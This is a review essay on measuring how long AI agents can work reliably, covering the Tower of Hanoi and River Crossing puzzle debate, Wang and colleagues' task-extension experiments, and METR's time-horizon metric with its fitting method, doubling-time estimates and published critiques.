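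Shojaee and colleagues also wrote the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, and Checker Jumping gave the same result. They see this as a further limit on reasoning. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models must have a correct plan for Tower of Hanoi, because they follow it for many moves, and that they fail in executing it. Both groups accept that the models fail while carrying out a known procedure, but they disagree about whether to count this as a failure of reasoning.

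### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He makes three main objections to the experiments.

Lawsen argues first that the models ran out of space or stopped on purpose. At about 10 tokens (pieces of text) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for 13. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. This explains failures on the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed sizes above 12 disks. It does not explain the collapse at seven to nine disks, as Lawsen partly concedes, because a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. He suggests that models misjudge their limits and stop early, but the simulator typically found a wrong move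 after about 40 of the 255 moves, whereas a model that only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list.

His second objection is correct. The original River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and the models scored zero on them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles. It gives the rule that a boat for k people can carry up to 2k − 1 pairs across if k is at most 3, and any number of pairs if k is 4 or more. The revised Apple paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Its main finding on River Crossing still holds, because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

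Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. Nearly all the answers were right, though he says he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The result shows that the models could write out the procedure. It is weaker evidence of problem-solving, because this program is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out. It also doesn't show whether the models can carry out the steps themselves, because the computer makes the moves.

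The program is the better answer if the goal is to solve the puzzle. But the list of moves is the relevant test of how long a model can work without making a mistake, because much real work cannot be done by a short program.

### Long puzzles and hard puzzles

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles.

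Tower of Hanoi solutions are long but repetitive. On every other move, the solver shifts the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction. On the moves in between, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place, so it never has to search. In River Crossing, several boatloads are usually possible, and one that looks sensible may not lead to a solution. Lawsen argues that the Apple team's measure of complexity, the minimum number of moves, doesn't distinguish mechanical work from difficult choices. His own example is Blocks World, where the number of options at each step grows with the square of the number of blocks. The Blocks World prompt also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, although the simulator accepted any valid solution.

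The amount of searching doesn't fully explain the results, however. River Crossing with three pairs has at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, since each of the six people and the boat can be on one of two banks, while eight disks can stand on three pegs in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar comparison and suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. If so, the number of moves a model can manage partly measures how familiar the puzzle is.

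Checker Jumping could help separate these explanations, because it never offers more than four legal moves. Models' accuracy still collapsed with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. But the puzzle is less familiar than Tower of Hanoi, and a wrong move can't be undone, so the solver has to look ahead. The four puzzles differ in too many ways to show which property matters most.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) separates three properties that it argues limit how well a model can learn such a puzzle: how local the moves are, how many moves are available, and how fast the solution grows with the size of the puzzle. Solution length grows in proportion to the number of blocks in Blocks World, with the square of the number of checkers in Checker Jumping, and exponentially with the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi. River Crossing has no single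 formula, because the length also depends on the boat. Adding one piece therefore lengthens the solution by a different amount in each puzzle, so a collapse at size eight in one can't be compared with a collapse at size four in another.

### Making agents' tasks longer

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to more practical work. They lengthened tasks in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. One method, *depth extension*, inserts extra steps that even an ideal agent could not skip, such as a permission check before changing a file. The other, *breadth extension*, joins several independent tasks into one. The intrinsic horizon is then the sum of the separate horizons plus any actions needed for coordination:

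H\* = H₁\* + H₂\* + … + Hₖ\* + ε

The main experiments used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. In every area, success fell sharply once tasks were extended beyond some level. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few extensions, and robot tasks became much harder with even the smallest extension. Agents working with operating systems and databases remained successful through more extensions.

Some of this decline would occur even if agents did each part of a long task as well as they would do it alone. An agent that succeeds at each of several independent tasks 80% of the time will complete two in a row 64% of the time, three 51% and four 41%. If the tasks are independent and equally difficult, each added task should therefore lower the success rate by fewer percentage points than the one before. Wang and colleagues generally found the reverse, a slow decline followed by a steep drop. Either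 the agents got worse as the work went on, or the later extensions added more steps than the earlier ones.

The charts can't settle this because they plot success against the level of extension, s, not H\*. The paper also first defines s as the number of decision points on the longest path through a task, so a simple sequence has s = 1, but in the charts s is the number of subtasks joined together, so three independent tasks in a row have s = 3.

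To find out why agents failed, the researchers had a language model sort failed attempts into seven overlapping categories. Planning errors and memory failures were both prominent. In one planning error, an agent looking for the most popular answer on a forum did not change the sorting from "New" to "Top". In one memory failure, an agent filtered a shop's products to show only new ones, then much later put a refurbished item in the basket. According to the paper, both kinds of failure become dominant as tasks get longer.

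The evidence for this sorting is limited. Two experts independently labelled 40 failures, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84, also on 40 failures. The total number of failures is unclear, because the paper gives "3100+" as both the number of attempts and the number of failed attempts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems and recommend better planning and memory systems. Their comparison of two models from different companies can't establish the conclusion about size. When Sinha and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family on the dictionary task, the larger ones completed many more steps. That task required no planning, though, so size may not help as much with the planning errors that Wang and colleagues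 found.

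## METR's time horizon: how it is computed and what it shows

The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to its difficulty, even across four puzzles, and it is hard to define a step that applies to both fixing a program and looking up a fact. METR therefore measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and applied it to models from GPT-2 (2019) to OpenAI's o3 (2025).

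The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can work on its own. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore need only a fraction of that time for a task that takes a person two hours.

### Tasks from one second to 30 hours

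The original suite has 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | single steps in software work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | software, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | research engineering in machine learning |

In one of the shortest tasks, the solver picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password ("credentials.txt"). In a medium-length task, which takes people 56 minutes, the solver works out from example files how to convert one data format to another, then writes a program to do it. In a long task, which takes people eight hours, the solver speeds up a program that tests financial trades on past data. The goal is to make it 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without losing any of its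 functions.

Kwa and colleagues at first used only HCAST and RE-Bench. GPT-3 scores zero on these tasks, so they could measure only models from 2023 onwards, and the growth rate depended heavily on which models they included. The horizon doubled about every six months over the whole period, but about every three months among models from 2024 alone. They later added the shortest tasks, SWAA, to extend the record back to GPT-2, and wrote them without looking at how any model performed on them.

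METR counts work as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. So joining independent tasks together, as Wang and colleagues did in their breadth extension, doesn't make a longer task in METR's sense. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem.

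### How people set the length of a task

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the longer tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in an app that timed only reading the question and choosing an answer, because the usual set-up can add tens of seconds to a task that takes two seconds.

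In total, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. For each HCAST task, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the ordinary average is 2.5 hours but the geometric mean is

√(1 × 4) = 2 hours

This gives less weight to one very slow attempt, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts models' success better. They exclude failed attempts, although only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. For 21 HCAST tasks, they had no usable human times and estimated the length themselves.

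RE-Bench fixes the time instead of the goal. Its tasks have no natural end, since a program can always be made a little faster, so people had eight hours to do as well as they could. Each task therefore counts as eight hours long, and a model passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Running and scoring the models

Most models used a simple harness that runs each command the model issues and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. OpenAI's o1 had trouble with tools, so the researchers gave it a more elaborate harness, in which the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and rates all six. The harness then runs the highest-rated command.

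Each model tried each task about eight times, or six times for later models, according to METR's tracker. A program scores every attempt, but the analysis uses only whether the attempt succeeded or failed. On tasks with graded scores, a model succeeds only if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance, so a model that gets nine-tenths of the way there fails.

HCAST contains families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of several sizes, and a model that can solve one member of a family can often solve the others. To stop large families from dominating the result, Kwa and colleagues give each task the weight

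weight = 1 / √(number of tasks in its family)

Each task in a family of nine has a weight of one third, so the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks. Without weights, it would count as much as nine. The weighting is a compromise between treating every task as new evidence and treating a whole family as a single task.

### From successes to a horizon

When Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models, human time explained about four-fifths of the variation from task to task. They describe this relationship for each model with a logistic curve:

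P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by β. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the model's successes and failures most probable.

METR's curve has the same shape as the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans instead of on the models' own scores. METR can therefore fit the curve to each model separately and express the result as a length of time.

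Suppose a model has a horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. The formula gives these success rates:

| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −4 | 92% |
| 30 minutes | −3 | 86% |
| 1 hour | −2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | +1 | 35% |
| 16 hours | +2 | 23% |

To find the *80% horizon*, the length at which the model succeeds four times in five, take the logarithm of the odds and divide by the slope:

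ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings

240 / 2^2.31 ≈ 48 minutes

A model with a four-hour horizon is therefore reliable, in this modest sense, on tasks of about 48 minutes. The same calculation for a 99% success rate gives 71 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

The factor of five in this example is typical. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If every step of a task were equally risky and any mistake ruined the task, the factor would be only about three, as calculated above for compounding errors. Real success rates fall more gradually with task length, partly because tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for a model. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on around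 a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success at a given task length therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks, rather than varying results on the same task.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an unusually flat curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. These values imply a slope of about 0.4. With a slope of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes. Whether Opus 4.5 was a big advance on its predecessors therefore depends on which horizon is used.

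### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b · (release date)

doubling time = 1 / b

On METR's figures from January 2026, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes in August 2025. Between these two models, the horizon grew by a factor of 61, or 5.9 doublings, in 29 months, which is one doubling every 4.9 months. The regression uses every leading model in the chosen period, so its result doesn't depend on one pair alone.

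For the twelve leading models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It therefore grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. The researchers calculated the interval with a *bootstrap*, which simulates the luck involved in choosing the tasks. They drew task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, allowing repeats at every stage. They then recalculated the trend from the resampled data, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times.

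Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in the horizon of any one model. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for AI systems given how long they take people, every measured horizon will be too long. If all the horizons are twice their true length, every point on the logarithmic plot is one doubling too high, but the slope of the trend line is unchanged.

An error in the slope also affects long-range forecasts much more than an error in the current horizon does. The paper uses the example of o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would take 0.6 years longer, whereas if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

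The straight line fits the logarithms of the horizons very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while a line through the horizons themselves fits badly because nearly all the growth in minutes came at the end. But twelve points can't rule out that growth will level off later, since the early part of such a curve looks exponential. There was already a hint that growth was speeding up, because o3 lay above the line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

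### The figures since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which keeps the method but enlarges the suite to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made recent models' 50% horizons too long. According to METR (2026), the correction shortened them by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

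The table keeps the three sets of figures apart. Those in the first two columns of results predate the correction.

| Model | Date | Original suite | Version 1.1, uncorrected | Version 1.1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 3.5 min | 4 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 min | – | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 min | – | 40 min |
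| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | 60 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 min | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 min | 214 min | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | – | – | at least 16 hours |

Most of the corrected figures are rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March and added to its chart in May, comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

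Figures from different columns aren't comparable. GPT-5's horizon is 56% longer in the second column than in the first, though the model is the same. METR attributes such differences mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks and accepts that the enlarged suite measures a slightly different quantity from the original.

The newest models are also the hardest to measure. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the longest tasks in the suite, leaving few hard enough to set an upper limit on its horizon, and its 95% interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview's interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR's tracker now labels any measurement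 above 16 hours unreliable, and METR (2026) had already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February.

These are METR's doubling times for different sets of models. All of them predate the correction.

| Suite and horizon | Models from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50% | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Original, 80% | 2019–2025 | 204 days | 3.5 times |
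| Original without SWAA, 50% | 2023–2025 | 172 days | 4.4 times |
| Original, 50% | 2024 | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| Version 1.1, 50% | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Version 1.1, 50% | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, 50% | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

In both versions, later starting points give faster growth. Over the whole period the two versions nearly agree, with doubling times of 207 and 196 days. For recent models they differ much more, at 143 and 89 days. The horizon grows about sixfold in a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one. The correction can explain only a little of this, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, while a doubling time of 89 days produces about eight doublings in two years. The larger problem is that the recent trends are estimated from few models.

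In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. This is close to the four months that people now often quote for the 50% horizon.

### What the longer horizons consist of

A model can reach a longer horizon by knowing more, making fewer mistakes, or recovering from the mistakes it makes. Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1 from a year later, and sorted the failures by main cause.

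| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| giving up early or submitting without checking | 8 | 16 |
| wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| other | 1 | 1 |

The first row has changed most. GPT-4 often ran the same faulty command again and again. In one attempt at a small debugging task, a later GPT-4 version misplaced a backslash and never managed to fix it. On the same task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first added code in the wrong place and then duplicated it, but after several failed repairs it rewrote the whole file and succeeded.

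This fits the results of Sinha and colleagues on the dictionary task, where ordinary models did worse after seeing their own mistakes and reasoning models did not. In most of METR's tasks, a model can still succeed after a single error, so the ability to recover can lengthen its horizon a great deal even if errors remain common. o1 solved more of the tasks than GPT-4, so its failures come from harder ones, and the counts don't show that it gave up more readily.

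Higher spending does not fully explain the longer horizons either. More than 80% of the successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a skilled engineer would have earned for the same work, at an assumed $143.61 an hour. Most models also stopped improving well before they used up their allowance, at least with these harnesses.

### Time Horizon 2

Adding longer tasks to a saturated suite would take a lot of human time, because the method relies on people attempting the tasks. All the human attempts behind the original suite took 2,529 hours, which is enough time for only 15 attempts at a task that takes a working month. Kwa and colleagues also expected that many long, realistic tasks would need human graders.

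METR published a new version, Time Horizon 2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as part of a wider set of tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks are far longer than the old ones by METR's estimate, and some are more open-ended.

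METR found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at programming. Press reports give a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between the January figures of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023, so the longer tasks showed no sharp slowdown. But the new suite again changes what METR is measuring, so horizons on it may not be comparable with those in the table above. Newsroom America also describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but that is the more recent rate, and the original paper found seven months.

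### The same method on other work

Kwa and colleagues tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI later found to contain many faulty tests. Experienced programmers had sorted its tasks into four groups by how long they expected a fix to take, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, but nobody had timed people doing them. So the researchers assigned each group a typical time, such as 30 minutes for the group from 15 minutes to an hour, and fitted the same curve to published results.

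| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

The growth is again roughly exponential, but the horizon doubles about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and more than sixtyfold on these.

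The expected times probably explain much of the difference. The analysis had assumed about 4 minutes for each of four tasks in the group under 15 minutes, but when METR had people do them, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Weaker models succeed mainly on the easy tasks, so their horizons came out too short, which made the later growth look steeper. Errors in the human times at one end of the scale can therefore make a doubling time wrong even when the models' scores are right.

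A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. On a handful of real jobs from one of METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the project. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Judging by the maintainer's time, the job should have been easy for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but they failed all of about 30 attempts. Overall, the contractors' times roughly predicted the models' results. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, since somebody who knows the project might need far less.

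METR compared nine benchmarks in 2025 and found that time horizons follow similar exponential trends across fields but differ greatly between fields at any given time. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 12-hour horizon in software may have a horizon of minutes in another field.

The method hardly worked for questions about videos, where length barely predicted whether a model would answer correctly. A person needs two hours to watch a two-hour film, but the question may concern one short scene and be no harder than a question about a brief clip. A time horizon is meaningful only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The method suits cybersecurity better, since breaking into a system usually takes a chain of dependent steps. The UK AI Security Institute uses the same approach to track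 models' progress on cyber tasks.

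## How far the time horizon can be trusted

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He still defends the growth rate, which would not change if the estimates for all models shared the same error. It would change if only the newest models were affected, so an objection's effect on the growth rate depends on which kind of error it describes.

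### A penalty that flattened the curves

METR's correction of March 2026 concerned how it fitted each model's success curve. METR explains that its program, instead of simply choosing the horizon and slope β that made the results most probable, had maximised

10 · (log-probability of the results) − β²

The last term penalises steep curves, so every fitted curve came out slightly too shallow. For strong models this lengthened the 50% horizon. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and the suite has few tasks much longer than that. The fit then has to extrapolate to the 50% point:

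slope 0.60: 1.386 / 0.60 = 2.31 doublings beyond one hour, or 5.0 hours

slope 0.55: 1.386 / 0.55 = 2.52 doublings beyond one hour, or 5.7 hours

The slightly flatter curve adds about 16% to the horizon, but for weak models, which fail most of the suite, the penalty tended to shorten it.

Failures on very easy tasks can distort the result in the same way. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks far below the horizon, so a few failures there make the fitted curve much flatter. METR tested this by rescoring Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had solved every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

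METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. These results generally stay inside METR's published intervals, but the intervals are very wide, and most of the alternatives shift the estimates in the same direction. The published 50% horizons of the newest models are therefore more likely to be too long than too short.

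### Too few long tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Long tasks are a particular weakness. Version 1.1 of the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

METR finds that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Errors this large can make a model appear to manage longer work than it does, because tasks with overestimated lengths end up among the longest in the suite. For example, if several tasks really take 6 hours and METR's estimates for them range from 3 to 12, a model that solves the ones listed at 12 hours is credited with 12-hour work. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which counts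 every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, cuts recent horizons by 10–15%.

This error mostly affects the newest models. METR found that noise in the task lengths made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so the noise could make recent growth look faster than it was. Time Horizon 2 adds much longer tasks, which can set a better upper limit on a model's horizon. But Newsroom America describes their human times as estimates too, so the tasks' true lengths remain uncertain.

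### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the assumption with a flexible curve f that all the models share:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

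Here α is the model's ability, t is the human time, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method amounts to making f a straight line. The fitted f is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the time horizon isn't an *interval scale*, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius.

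To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, but for most individual models the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 period. Some of these models' revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give almost the same curve.

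Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the abilities α on a suitable scale, these matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where it measures human time poorly.

That is reassuring about the past, but it doesn't extend to longer tasks. If difficulty rises slowly between tasks that take people a day and tasks that take them a week, horizons would shoot up with little gain in ability, whereas a steep rise would make progress seem to stall. METR released its suite of longer tasks a month after this warning. In March it had said that its model ignored the difference between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI, and it had not yet explored a remedy.

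### Whose time is it?

A task's length also depends on the people who did it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. METR paid them by the hour, at $50 to $100, which gave them a reason to work slowly, though it also paid bonuses for speed. Witkin argues that results from such a small, selected group don't generalise to software engineers at large, and that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

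METR acknowledges that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish the tasks faster, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a quarter. It argues that errors in individual times hardly affect the measured growth rate of the horizon, because the longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this defence in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, so ErnestScribbler recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included.

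| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| including uncertainty in the human times | intervals widen by 14% |
| counting people's failed attempts | horizons rise by 28–47% |
| assuming a systematic error as large as the spread between people | horizons move by a factor of 2.3, up or down |

The factor of 2.3 is the effect of an assumed error, and ErnestScribbler did not find that METR's times are wrong by that much. Failed attempts matter because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

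Witkin's objection is therefore strong against reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of an average programmer's time, but much weaker against the growth rate. A bias could remain if the more skilled people did the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

If METR's four-minute tasks really take four minutes but its eight-hour tasks would take ordinary professionals 16 hours, the gap between them would be 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9, and a measured doubling time of seven months would really be 6.1 months. Errors in METR's own estimates for long tasks could similarly make the measured doubling time too long or too short. According to METR's note, its researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that such errors could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

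### Tasks that models may have seen

Witkin also suspects contamination. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the original suite. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. If models had memorised some of the answers, their horizons would be too long by an unknown amount.

METR checked whether published solutions inflate the time horizon by leaving out the tasks in the newer suite whose text and solutions are public, about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, and some rose. This is good evidence against a large general effect, though the check would miss any effect from private tasks that resemble material on the web.

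Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on the public research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. It succeeded on every attempt at one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, because the model is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem. Even so, a handful of tasks added almost five hours to its horizon.

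METR has also found exponential trends on other benchmarks. Witkin, replying to a reader at Transformer, which published his essay, says those benchmarks share the same faults. Many rely on guesses of how long the tasks take humans, and AI companies train hard for all of them, so they can all be wrong in the same direction.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the compounding formula with minutes instead of steps, and it makes the 50% horizon h a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

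P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

80% horizon = h · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 · h

If this were right, one number would be enough to calculate a model's success rate at any task length. The 99% horizon, which METR can't measure, would be 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit. In the original suite its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later concluded that the failure rate probably isn't constant but falls as a task proceeds. A standard formula from the study of survival times allows for this:

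P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 the formula gives a constant half-life, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. For Opus 4.5, a k of about 0.48 matches both of METR's horizons.

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 63% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 25% |

The falling rate gives more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. Models tend to solve some tasks of a given length every time and others never, as GPT-5 did. This produces the same pattern, so the falling rate needn't mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Nguyen and Fithian report that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent and METR's curve were right.

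*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay with METR's logistic curve on a collection of mathematical programming problems. Both curves gave similar rankings of the models. The paper warns that a horizon summarises results on one benchmark and does not measure a mechanism.

Some of the gap between 93 and 27 minutes may come from METR's fitting, since the penalty, failures on easy tasks and noise in the task lengths all tend to lower 80% horizons. But they don't explain all of it, because when METR adjusted Opus 4.6's results for noise, using four different curves, the 80% horizon was 17–23% of the 50% horizon, well below Ord's 32%.

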